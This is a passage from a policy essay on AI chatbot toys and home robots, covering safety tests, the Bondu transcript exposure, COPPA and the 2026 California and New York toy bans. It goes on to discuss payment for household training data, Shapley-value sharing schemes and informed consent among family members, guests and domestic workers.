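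The 27% figure needs some care because adults did the testing and deliberately raised risky subjects, and Common Sense Media does not report how many outputs they rated. In the group's poll, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys had heard of the toy saying something inappropriate, and the group concludes that the real rate is much higher. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 27% is a share of answers to difficult questions and the 4% is a share of families. The poll's more telling result is that a third of those parents did not know whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate.

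All of these tests measure a toy's responses. Anyone can buy a toy bear, ask it about knives and publish the answer, but testers cannot learn from the bear what the company does with the transcript. The tests are therefore good evidence that makers have released toys before they were ready, but only weak evidence about whether makers use children's conversations to train AI.

### The Bondu transcripts

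In January 2026, a week after Common Sense Media published its advice, WIRED reported that two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had logged in to the toy maker Bondu's web portal for parents and staff with an ordinary Google account. They could read more than 50,000 chat transcripts, nearly every conversation that children had held with the company's plush dinosaur, apart from those that parents or staff had deleted. The portal also displayed children's names and birth dates, the names of relatives, and the goals that parents had set for their child.

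Bondu took the portal down within minutes of hearing from the researchers and reopened it the next day with proper checks. The company said it found no sign that anyone else had got in.

The exposure was a security failure, and the researchers did not find that Bondu had trained a model on the conversations. But the company had created the records that training would need and linked them to named children. Parents who used the transcripts knew that Bondu stored them, but could not have known that the only protection was a login anyone could pass.

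### Parental consent under US law

The main alternative to a ban is parental consent, which US law already requires. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know that a user is under 13. The operator must tell parents what it collects and get verifiable parental consent before collecting a child's personal information. Parents can also see the data, have it deleted and refuse further collection. To verify consent, the operator checks that an adult is agreeing, for instance through a card payment, a signed form or an identity document. This check doesn't show whether the adult understood what they agreed to.

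The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, published a major revision of its rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. Companies must now let parents agree to the collection and use of their child's data while refusing its disclosure to third parties. Disclosure requires a separate verified consent, unless it is "integral" to the service.

This part of the rule does not mention AI, but the commission wrote in the accompanying commentary that disclosing a child's data "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to the service. A toy maker can probably rely on the parent's first consent to send a child's question to OpenAI for an answer, but it needs a second consent if OpenAI also wants to train on the question.

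The change does not apply to a maker's own training in the same way. A maker could still ask for a single consent that covers improving its own AI, as Embodied did for Moxie, as long as it described the use and did not share the recordings. The revised rule's storage limits may restrict the maker more. A company cannot keep children's personal information indefinitely, and it must write down why it needs the data and when it will delete it.

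Transcripts are a more serious gap. COPPA counts recordings of a child's voice as personal information and, since the revision, voiceprints and faceprints too. It covers most other details about a child only when the company combines them with something that identifies the child or the device, such as a name or an account number. If a maker deletes the audio and truly separates the text from every identifier, COPPA may no longer apply to the text. Embodied and Miko both described their stored transcripts in roughly these terms. Such transcripts are still useful for training.

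In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. Amazon had kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The commission pointed out that children speak differently from adults, so the recordings gave Amazon a valuable database for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon paid $25 million and had to stop using that data to train its algorithms. It did not have to destroy models it had already trained, as Ring did in a case announced the same day.

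The case supports the earlier estimate that children's conversation is the most valuable data a talking toy can collect. But the commission based it on storage and broken deletion promises, and did not argue that training on children's speech is wrong in itself. A company that obtained proper consent and deleted data on request could have done much of the same training lawfully.

A second case involved actual toys, robots that children aged 6 to 14 build and program through an app. In September 2025 the US government alleged that the app, from the Chinese company Apitor, contained another company's software, which collected children's locations without their parents' knowledge or consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay. Its robots are not chatbots, but many AI toys also depend on a phone app. Experts have warned that such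 apps track users and collect personal data (Amir, 2026, *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*).

These cases help explain why the children's groups distrust a system built on consent. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, had the means to honour deletion requests, but the commission accused it of failing to do so. Parents of children with Apitor toys could hardly have refused data collection they had not heard about. Miko advertises a certificate of compliance with COPPA from the kidSAFE programme, yet it left its robot's side of thousands of conversations open to the public. A consent system gives parents rights, but they depend on the company, or on a researcher who happens to look, to find out whether those rights are being respected.

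### The bans in California and New York

California's SB 867 became law on 10 September 2026, after passing the state senate unanimously and the assembly by 74 votes to 1. From 1 January 2027, it bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot, or offering them to retailers. The final text (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Earlier versions set the limit at 18. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. This definition excludes ordinary voice assistants and video-game characters that talk only about the game.

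New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits making, distributing or selling toys for children 12 and under that have a built-in AI companion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 24 November 2026. The ban starts on the ninetieth day after signing and ends five years later, which works out to February 2032, though press reports describe it as lasting through 2031.

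| | COPPA | California's SB 867 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Under 13 | Toys for under-16s | Toys for children of 12 and under |
| Main rule | Parental consent before collecting personal information | No toys with companion chatbots | No toys with AI companions |
| In force | Since 2000, with revised rules from 2025 | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 |
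| Who can sue | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | People whom a violation has injured | State attorney general |
| Money at stake | Civil penalties | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Recordings already collected | Parents can have them deleted | No rule | No rule |

The two states enforce their bans differently. In California, a plaintiff must show an injury to sue. New York's attorney general does not have to show one but can sue only an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. That plainly covers a toy's maker, but less clearly a shop that only stocks the toy, although the ban itself applies to sellers. Californian retailers asked to be liable only if they knew a toy broke the law, but the legislature did not add that rule.

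Other lawmakers have been less successful so far. A federal bill has been introduced and a Maryland bill failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

### Amazon's removals

Amazon began removing toys with AI chatbots from its website before either ban began. On 2 December 2026, Fairplay announced that the company was well on the way to removing most of them, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). The brands affected include Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo. Amazon will not sell such toys in California once the ban there takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Elsewhere, brands need Amazon's advance approval and must meet "additional safety and privacy requirements".

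Amazon's restriction probably matters more to most American families in the short term than the two state laws, but it is easier to reverse because Amazon can approve a brand whenever it likes. Franz told Newsweek that a few toys had slipped through and that nobody knew how the approvals would work. An earlier removal shows one way around such a system. The British group Alliance 4 Children had tested a plush bunny that made a sexual remark about children. Amazon took down the listing, but the group said the bunny was back two days later under a different seller's name. eBay had not followed Amazon by early December, and Amazon still sold AI companions for adults.

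Amazon has not published its privacy requirements. If they included a promise not to train on children's conversations, they would go further than either state's law. Amazon is also an odd company to rely on to uphold that principle, since it develops general models, sells a home robot and paid the penalty in the Alexa case.

### The argument that a ban preserves ignorance

Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, opposed the California bill while the legislature was still considering it. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) argues that researchers know very little about how AI toys affect children and that a ban would leave them knowing no more in 2031. Researchers can observe a child's first reactions to a toy in a laboratory, but they can learn how a year with it affects the child only by studying ordinary use at home.

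The supporters' case for a pause depends on using the time well. Children Now told the legislature that the pause would let experts develop safety standards, and Andrew Gounardes, the New York senator behind that state's bill, also wanted experts to study the toys' effects. In June 2026, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) still described a task force of state agencies that would do this work during the ban, but the printed bill no longer included one. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) shows that the first draft had a section on an interagency study, which lawmakers then removed. California's law does not order a study either, and neither law has an exception for research. On this point Hinduja is right about the laws as passed, because a pause without a study only delays the decision.

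But Hinduja overstates how much knowledge depends on sales. PIRG, Common Sense Media and the Cambridge researchers whom Hinduja cites all learned useful things in short tests, and the toys will remain on sale in most of the world. The Cambridge team watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and cheerfully changed the subject. In response, the team called for enforceable standards, tests with real children before release and clear labels.

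Hinduja's best example is Kumma. After PIRG published its findings in 2025, FoloToy withdrew the bear and checked its safety, and OpenAI suspended the company. When Kumma returned, it no longer explained how to light a match or talked about sex. Public testing had led to these fixes within weeks. But a year later, PIRG found the same faults in the panda and the bunny, from other companies. Publicity can get a company to fix a toy that testers happen to buy, while new toys keep coming out.

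Hinduja also objects that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike, so neither has a reason to invest in safety. Amazon's removals support this objection, since it removed the Miko 3 along with the panda even though the Miko 3 had improved since PIRG's previous tests.

Hinduja imagines a careful company whose toy records every conversation, lets parents read the transcripts, deletes them after 90 days and comes with working parental controls. The 90-day limit would be a clear improvement on Moxie's 18 months, but the company could still train a model on the transcripts before deleting them. Scrutiny works much less well for data than for speech, because anybody can hear a toy say something terrible but testers cannot see a training run. Enforceable standards could close this gap if they covered training and let inspectors look inside the companies.

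### How little the bans do about data

Hochul justified the New York law at its signing by saying the toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet on the Californian bill, opens with the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot on a screen. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists data privacy last among the risks, after sexual talk, dangerous advice and addictive features.

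Concerns about data did play some part. Gounardes's office complained that toys record family discussions in the background and that some share data with advertisers, and it cited the exposure of Miko's responses. But neither law includes a rule about data. The bans limit data collection only indirectly, by reducing the number of new toys that can do it.

The bans largely don't affect toys that families already own. Both states prohibit making and selling the toys, so a Miko that a family bought in 2025 can keep talking and its maker can keep saving transcripts. A company can also keep using the conversations it already has.

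The definitions depend on how the toy behaves towards the child, not on what the company stores. A teddy bear with a microphone, a camera and a fixed script can record a bedroom all day without being a companion chatbot. A harder case is a bear that chats with the child but keeps no memory from one day to the next, while its maker keeps every transcript. The bear cannot sustain a relationship in any obvious sense, so its maker could argue that the Californian ban does not apply. The best design for avoiding the ban might then be a toy with no lasting memory of the child, even if the company keeps the transcripts.

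The bans also don't cover robots that are not toys, even when children talk to them. Whether Eiliko counts as a toy in California would depend on whether EnergizeLab designed, marketed or manufactured it for play by under-16s, regardless of how many children use it. A NEO that tidies the house is clearly a household appliance, even if it tells the children jokes while it works.

The groups also object on grounds of consent but demand safety, which is a different problem. Suppose that by 2031 a maker can prove that its bear never mentions knives, discourages children from relying on it and sends them to a parent when they are sad. The maker would have met the demand in the November letter, but a six-year-old would understand training no better, and the parent would still be unable to check what the company did with the transcripts. If nobody can properly agree to training on what a child confides,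 the remedy is a rule against that training, whether or not the toy is safe to talk to.

Such a rule would be simpler than a ban on the toys, and their makers could still offer families a robot that remembers their child. New York's legislators have come closer to such a rule in a separate bill on chatbots, which would stop operators from keeping minors' data at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

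## The case for sharing the gains with the people recorded

A rule against training on children's confidences would leave companies free to train on most of what home robots record, such as kitchens, laundry and adults' small talk. Even if every adult agreed, some critics would still object because the company would keep nearly all the money. Their complaint is about value capture, meaning who gets the economic gain from data.

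Tau Robotics' customers in San Francisco pay for cleaning visits that also supply its training data, and they must stay on site throughout (Chowdhury, 2026, *Humanoid robots now cleaning homes in San Francisco for $30*). Another start-up in the city advertised $20 an hour for people to walk robot dogs through the streets, also to train AI (Compton, 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*). Comparing the two is a little unfair to Tau, since its customers get a clean floor and the dog walkers do a job. But companies will evidently pay for training data when they can't collect it as part of a sale.

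### Surplus, colonialism and unpaid work

Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* describes how Google, in its early years, used logs of people's searches to improve its search engine, so users got the value of their data back as better results. In 2001, under pressure from investors, Google also began using the logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff uses "behavioural surplus" to mean data beyond what a company needs to improve its service, and "surveillance capitalism" to mean the economic system that relies on it. Google's paying customers were advertisers, and its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

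By this definition, 1X collects no surplus when it uses video of a stuck dishwasher rack to improve its NEO humanoid, but a toy maker would if it licensed its transcripts to a developer of general models. Many cases fall in between, because the model that improves an owner's robot may also go into products for other people.

Zuboff is also mainly concerned with predictions about people, which companies sell to others who want to profit from what those people do next. The main example in the home is Amazon's Alexa, which in Zuboff's account learns how people live so that Amazon can predict when they will want a plumber or a takeaway. A model trained to fold shirts makes no predictions about their owner, so the theory fits fleet learning less well than it fits the profiles EnergizeLab kept of Eiliko's users, which included notes on isolation and mistrust.

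*Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) gave a second theory its name. A later essay shares the view that companies continuously extract economic value from human life through data, but places this within colonialism's centuries-old relationship with capitalism (Couldry and Mejias, 2022). On this view, companies now treat daily life as colonial powers treated land, as free for the taking.

The two theories differ on how much a reform could achieve. If surveillance capitalism began at Google in 2001, a law aimed at that business model might end it, but if it continues a much older pattern, companies will probably adopt another business model that takes something else. The colonial theory also raises the question of which countries gain. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports that men and women across India earn money by recording themselves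 doing household chores so that robots can learn them. The payment stops when the filming does, and the profits from the robots may well go to companies elsewhere. The comparison with colonialism is limited, however, because conquest involved killing and enslavement, and a family that buys a talking robot has suffered nothing of the kind.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, take a friendlier view of markets. They object that companies treat data as capital and ignore the users who created it, which weakens users' incentives and spreads the gains unequally. In their view, users earn nothing because a few large companies buy most of the data and face little competition, which keeps the price low. They propose "data labor unions" and raise the idea of a minimum data wage. Two of the five, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen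 Weyl, have also set out the argument for a general audience.

Chatting with a robot hardly feels like work. It resembles labour mostly in the bargaining position, because the company can easily do without any one household. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication about competition, argues that an individual cannot credibly threaten to withdraw her data from Facebook or Google unless they pay her fairly. A robot owner is in the same position with the company that collects her data.

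Zuboff rejects payment as a remedy. When Naughton (2019), in *'The goal is to automate us'*, asked what should be done, Zuboff compared data ownership to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work instead of opposing child labour. The comparison is persuasive for a child's secrets, because paying parents would give them a reason to let the company keep those secrets. It is much less persuasive for video of an adult's dishwasher, which most people would not mind selling at the right price.

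### How a household pays three times

A household can buy a robot, pay a subscription to keep it working, and supply the data that trains the company's next model. Moxie's buyers come closest to doing all three. They bought the robot from Embodied, and its new owner, Moxie Robots, charges them $468 a year for the service and reserves the right to use the child's data to improve its business. NEO's buyers pay for the robot and supply training video whenever they book an Expert session.

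Companies can reply that households already benefit because the data lowers the price. Tau gives roughly this explanation for its own prices. But Tau doesn't sell the same cleaning without recording, so customers have no price to compare against and can't tell whether the discount is $5, $50 or nothing.

The usual defence of not paying people for their data is weaker for robots than for websites. The ProMarket article concedes that Facebook and Google users get free services and entertainment in return for their data. A family that has bought its robot and pays a subscription isn't getting the service in exchange for data alone.

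### Whose skill the model learns

The household supplies only part of what fleet learning needs. In the dishwasher example, the home supplies the stuck rack, an operator supplies the movement that frees it, and a labeller writes the description. Most of the skill in the finished model comes from people who never owned a robot.

Operators are paid by the hour and receive nothing for the years in which thousands of robots may use their movements. Companies will say that operators and labellers agreed to do the job for a wage and are owed nothing more, just as a carpenter has no claim on the rent from a house. But a house doesn't take over the carpenter's next job, whereas Tau hopes to phase out its technicians. Each time an operator handles an unusual problem well, the need for future operators falls a little.

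People who film their own chores are in between, because they supply both the skill and the home. People do this work in the United States as well as India. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes an American gig-work app that usually finds shifts for line cooks and now pays people to wear a camera while they do tasks.

### Dividing 19 points among three households

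Suppose the company wanted to pay households fairly. Its robot successfully unloads a dishwasher on 50% of attempts. Data from one household raises this to 60%, data from a second to 66%, and data from a third to 69%. The three households are equally useful, so the success rate would have risen by the same steps whichever order they joined in.

A company that pays no more than it must will offer each household only what the company would lose if that household alone left. That is 3 points each, so the three households receive 9 of the 19 points gained and the company keeps 10. Researchers call this measure "leave-one-out", and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, reject it as inequitable. It also fails completely when two homes have the same dishwasher and either could teach the robot everything about it. The company would lose nothing if one left, so neither would earn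 anything.

Paying the households in order of arrival (10, 6 and 3 points) would distribute the whole gain, but it would reward whoever happened to sign up first. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the rewards of cooperation, averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here φᵢ is household i's share and n is the number of households. The sum runs over every group S of the other households, including the empty group. |S| is the group's size, and V(S) is the gain from its data alone. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the households in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is how much household i's data adds to the group's gain.

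Each of the three households joins first in a third of the possible orders and adds 10 points, second in another third and adds 6, and last in the remaining third and adds 3. Its share is the average, 10/3 + 6/3 + 3/3, or about 6.3 points, and the three shares add up to 19.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the whole gain, equal contributors receive equal amounts, and anyone who contributes nothing receives nothing. Shares also add up across tasks, so a household's payment for dishwashers plus its payment for laundry equals its payment for both. According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), researchers usually justify the Shapley value on the grounds that it is the only division with all four properties.

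But this division leaves nothing for the company, although the households' data would be worth nothing without its robot and its model. The formula doesn't restrict who takes part, so the company can be counted too. It is equally likely to join after none, one, two or all three of the households, adding 0, 10, 16 or 19 points, so its share is the average, 11.25 points. The operators can also be counted as a single group, since there would be nothing to learn from without them.

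| How the 19 points are divided | Each household | All three households | Company | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each household gets the last one's contribution | 3 | 9 | 10 | – |
| Shapley, households only | 6.3 | 19 | 0 | – |
| Shapley, households and company | 2.6 | 7.75 | 11.25 | – |
| Shapley, households, company and operators | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Shapley, households acting as one, and company | 3.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | – |

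When the calculation includes the company, the households receive less than the 9 points that the stingy method gave them. Supporters of sharing the gains therefore can't cite the Shapley value alone as proof that companies underpay. They first have to show that the company deserves less credit for building the robot than the calculation gives it. The last row is more useful to them. Three households that bargain as one get 9.5 points, because the company can no longer play them off against each other.

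The company would also need to measure V, which takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation means training a model on every possible combination of households. Three households have eight combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* gets an estimate from 64 random orders and smaller stand-in models. Ghorbani and Zou save time by stopping partway through each order, once adding more data hardly changes the result.

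Some data makes a model worse, so its contribution is negative. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting disease, and the records from Nottingham made the predictions of colon cancer worse. They suspect that Nottingham's patients differed from the general population. Data from an unusual home could likewise make a robot slightly worse in ordinary homes, and a company that tested its robot only in ordinary homes would give that data a negative value. The company would not charge the family, but if it raised their payment to zero, the shares would add up to more than the total gain.

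### Why the price falls towards zero

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains why people may sell their data for almost nothing even when they value their privacy highly. One person's data reveals information about others, which lowers the price those others can get for their own data.

Their example has two users, who could be brothers talking to companion robots about their family. The company values what it can learn about each brother at 1. The first brother values his privacy at 0.5, so he is willing to sell. The brothers' lives are so similar that his conversations reveal nearly everything about the second brother, who therefore has little left to protect and will accept a price near zero. Once the second brother sells, his data reveals the first one's secrets too, so the first can't charge much either, and the company gets both sets of data for almost nothing.

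If the second brother values his privacy at 3, the company gains 2 and the brothers lose 3.5 between them, a net loss of 1.5. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between companies does not fix this and may make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off if the market for data closed.

Other economists think data markets lead to too little sharing, because data improves products and helps companies innovate. The two views may apply to different recordings. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the company profits from knowing about a particular person. This fits conversations well, but a company that trains a robot on dishwashers gains nothing from knowing whose they are.

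The price of dishwasher data can still fall, because each additional hour improves a model less. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on first-person video of people using their hands, adapted them to robots and tested them in simulation. The success rate in unfamiliar scenes rose from 49.1% with 100 hours of video to 73.2% with 50,000, a roughly constant gain of about 2.7 points each time the hours doubled.

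On that curve, an extra hour of data raises the success rate 500 times as much for a company with 100 hours as for one with 50,000. A household that supplied one hour a week for a year would raise the larger company's success rate by about 0.004 points. If half the households left and took their data with them, its success rate would fall by only 2.7 points.

Variety in the training data matters more than the number of hours recorded. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that robots handle new places and objects better as the number of training places and objects grows, but finds no such clear pattern for extra demonstrations in the same places. A fair scheme would therefore pay a household mostly for joining and much less for its hundredth hour, since a flat hourly rate would overpay the people who use their robot most.

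Companies also have alternatives to their customers' data. *HumanScale* (2026) compares models trained on 5,000 hours of first-person human video with models trained on 5,000 hours of robot data. The models trained on human video had about 20% lower error on unfamiliar tasks. But the robot data came from laboratories, so the result doesn't show that video of people is better than data from robots in thousands of real homes. Ma and colleagues got their best real-world results by combining the two kinds of data. When they added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, the average success rate without further training rose from 20.0% to 30.5% across 20 tasks.

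Much of this video is already online. About four-fifths of Ma and colleagues' 50,000 hours came from internet videos, although Komando writes that companies buy footage because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet. Households that ask for too much therefore compete with paid camera wearers and with people who have already posted their videos.

### Objections to paying households

Early owners contribute the most useful data while their robots are at their worst, and later buyers get a better robot for the same price or less. Robot makers can argue that owners already share in the gains through lower prices and better robots, and improvements to the shared model do reach the people whose homes trained it. A NEO that learns to free a stuck rack is worth more to its owner. But owners benefit only while the company supports the robot, and Moxie's first owners lost that support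 when Embodied closed.

The tiny value of a single home's data is a reason to keep payments simple, since a Shapley calculation of each home's contribution isn't worth doing for a few cents. It doesn't justify paying nothing, because the company benefits from the combined data of all the homes.

Another objection is that data can be reused without being used up, so charging for each use could discourage valuable ones. A family that shares a recording loses only some privacy, and the same recording can train many models. This is a good argument for sharing data widely, but robot makers rarely do so, partly because exclusive data gives them an advantage over competitors. Ma and colleagues have released their whole collection and their trained models for anyone to use, which spreads the gains without paying anyone. Open release suits video of hands chopping onions much better than a widower's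 private conversations with his robot.

The most serious objection is that payment may induce poor families to sell privacy that richer families can afford to keep. From 2016 until journalists exposed the programme in January 2019, for example, Facebook paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that let it monitor nearly everything they did on their phones. Twenty dollars a month means far more to a poor teenager than to a lawyer. Paying parents for a child's conversations is worse, because the parents receive the money while the child gives up the privacy.

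Unpaid collection doesn't protect poor families either. If recording lowers Tau's price, the customers who most need a cheap cleaner already have the strongest reason to accept being recorded. A visible payment would at least let people see what they are giving up and compare offers. Companies could also limit the pressure to accept by paying everyone the same modest amount, offering the full service to people who refuse, and never buying some kinds of data, such as what children tell a robot in confidence.

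### What payment could look like

**Discounts and direct payments.** Suppose 1X paid NEO owners $20, the robot-dog rate, for a one-hour Expert session each week. Each owner would receive $1,040 a year, about a sixth of the annual cost of renting NEO, and paying 10,000 owners would cost the company $10.4 million a year. That would be generous, because the remote employee does the work and the owner only provides the room.

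The same rate would not work for conversation. At 20 minutes a day, a family would earn about $2,430 a year, more than five times the price of a Moxie Robots subscription. No toy maker could afford that for every customer, which suggests most household conversation is not worth a wage.

In early 2025, Anker offered owners of its Eufy security cameras $2 for each clip of a thief stealing a parcel or trying a car door, which it wanted for training its detection software. It told them they could act out the thefts themselves. A robot maker might also welcome staged clips, since a dishwasher rack jammed on purpose is as hard to free as one jammed by accident.

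Paying volunteers for recordings is the remedy that companies use most, and it separates the sale of the robot from the purchase of data. It is also a cheap way to collect scarce kinds of conversation. At $20 an hour, a company would pay $80,000, or $200 per family, for a month of recordings from 400 volunteer families, enough to match the main archive of child speech. That rate is low for San Francisco, where the minimum wage passed $19 an hour in 2025. The families also get no share of what the model later earns, but they know what they are selling and can stop.

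A data trust is an independent body that holds people's data on their behalf, decides which companies may use it and on what terms, and can collect fees for them. It would solve part of the bargaining problem, because a company would have to negotiate with the trust instead of with one household at a time. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to control data from the sensors it planned to install in a Toronto neighbourhood, but abandoned the whole project in 2020, before the trust began.

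Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a more technical kind of go-between, which would alter each person's data to remove what it reveals about other people before passing it on. Anonymisation, by contrast, hides the identity of the person who shares the data. With Moxie, the go-between would remove what the child said about Ben. That would be difficult with real conversations, since much of what people tell a companion robot is about somebody else. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a uniform tax on data transactions, which could improve matters under some conditions. The tax is meant to reduce excessive sharing, not to compensate people, but a government could use the revenue to share the gains with everyone without working out what each household deserves.

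**Collective bargaining.** Lanier and Weyl imagine unions that could call data strikes and certify the quality of their members' data. Actors have come closest to this. After a 2023 strike in which AI was a central issue, the Hollywood studios agreed to get performers' consent for digital replicas of them and to pay for using the replicas.

Robot owners would find it much harder to strike effectively. They don't know one another, the company holds the customer list, and it would keep the data it had already recorded. On Ma and colleagues' curve, nearly every household would have to join a strike to hurt a company that already had plenty of data. Owners would have the most influence while the company has robots in only a few homes and each new home still makes a noticeable difference.

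Remote operators are much better placed to bargain than households. A few hundred of them could serve 10,000 homes, they work for the same employer, and many chores would stop if they stopped working. They could ask for a royalty on the models they train, or a guarantee of other work once the robots can operate without them. They would have to ask soon, because each session they complete helps train the robots to replace them and so weakens their bargaining position.

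## Whether everyone a robot records can give informed consent

A household has to know what it is handing over, whether it sells its recordings or gives them away by clicking "I agree". Informed consent means having the facts, understanding them and being free to refuse. Children's groups doubt that children, or in many cases their parents, can give it. Adults who buy a robot for themselves should find it easiest to give informed consent, so if they struggle, their visitors and people with dementia will probably struggle more.

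### Buyers who cannot picture the risks

Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans in the spring of 2024. They left privacy out of the advertisement and asked about privacy and security only near the end of each interview. The participants' average age was 46, and most were well educated. Each read a description of a robot that combined five real products, then talked through seven situations. In four, the robot was for the buyer, a child, an older relative or the whole household. In the other three, it helped with education, medical care or psychological therapy.

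Nearly everyone had raised a privacy worry by then, usually about cameras and microphones. Most still had little or no concern about buying the robot for themselves, but worried far more about giving one to a child. One woman had no concerns because the idea was so new to her, and said "I wouldn't even know where to begin". Another found it frightening how much Meta, Apple and Google know about people, but accepted it as part of a "social contract" with such companies.

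When the interviewers asked about AI, about half of the participants wanted to know more about the robot's model, including what data had trained it. But nobody mentioned the risk that matters most for training, which is that a model could memorise what they said and reveal it to other users. One woman was comfortable with medical uses as long as they stayed within HIPAA, the medical privacy law. HIPAA doesn't cover ElliQ or most other robots that people buy for their homes, so she would have been relying on a protection she didn't have.

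Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common such gaps are. The participants had used smart-home devices and chatbots, so they probably understood more than the average buyer would. But none had lived with a robot like this, and people may learn what a product does by using it.

The interviewers misled the participants too. To make the robot seem real, they said they were helping a company that was developing it. An ethics board had approved this, and afterwards the researchers explained the deception and offered to remove anyone's data, though no one asked them to. People who buy a robot seldom get a plain account of what happened and a chance to withdraw all their data.

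### One owner, several people

Most homes contain more than one person, and usually only one of them sets up the robot. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, studied members of the same household together. In the summer of 2025, 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households, met Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen, in a laboratory furnished like a living room. A researcher in the room openly controlled the robot. Participants marked on a plan of their own home where a robot could go, discussed hypothetical situations, and designed features that would make them comfortable.

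Every household wanted to decide when the robot collects data and what it keeps. Most participants opposed sharing data with the manufacturer without their explicit consent. Almost all households wanted physical controls, such as an off button, a lens cover or removable storage. Most participants wanted a separate profile for each person, so that one family member couldn't look up what another had told the robot.

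The families disagreed about who should be in charge of the robot. One mother suggested sending it to her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother wondered which of them the robot should obey. A 64-year-old woman asked how anyone would know whether someone else in the house had left the robot recording to watch them later.

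A company that needed permission from everyone it recorded would get much less data. Suppose each member of a family of four has a 70% chance of agreeing to let their data be used for training, and each decides independently. All four would agree in only 24% of families. Relatives influence each other, so the real figure would probably be higher, but a company would still have reason to prefer one signature per household.

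Careful consent also takes work. Some participants wanted to review the robot's data every night or every month before the company could train on it. At 20 minutes of talk a day, the rate assumed earlier, a month's transcripts would be about 78,000 words and take roughly five hours to read. Several people said they wouldn't own a robot that needed so much attention. One man found the thought of repeatedly telling the robot what not to collect "a little too much". His partner didn't want to manage the data at all and said the company could have it.

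These were mostly white, well-educated families who spent up to two hours with one robot. Many expected their preferences to change after living with it. That experience could make their consent better informed, but it could also weaken it, because one couple expected to stop noticing when the robot was recording something private.

### Visitors and people who work in the home

About half the households wanted to restrict what guests could do with the robot, and several proposed a "guest mode". Some families wanted this mode to keep the robot inactive unless a household member gave permission, and others wanted it to limit what the robot could say or do. Most were concerned about their own privacy, such as a guest accessing the family's data. But some felt uncomfortable recording guests without asking, and suggested unplugging the robot or getting the guest's agreement first. One couple would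 tell visitors what the robot could and couldn't do and let them decide.

To switch on guest mode automatically, the robot has to recognise that someone isn't a member of the household. The participants suggested that it do this by face, voice or another biometric, which would mean analysing visitors before they had consented. The owner could avoid this by switching guest mode on by hand, but would have to remember to do so.

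Researchers have paid these people little attention. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 publications about values and social robots. It lists the invasion of bystanders' privacy among the concerns, but classifies 24 of the publications under health care and only one under the home.

Cleaners, nannies and home carers may find it harder than guests to refuse to be recorded. The families in Li and colleagues' study discussed guests and even a mail carrier. But a guest comes for an evening and can leave, while a cleaner may come every week and would lose her pay by leaving. Her employer also controls the robot and could use its recordings to check how long she spent on the kitchen. If the robot is a humanoid, the recordings might show exactly the movements that its maker wants it to learn. She would then be helping to train a machine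 to do her job, without having any say in it.

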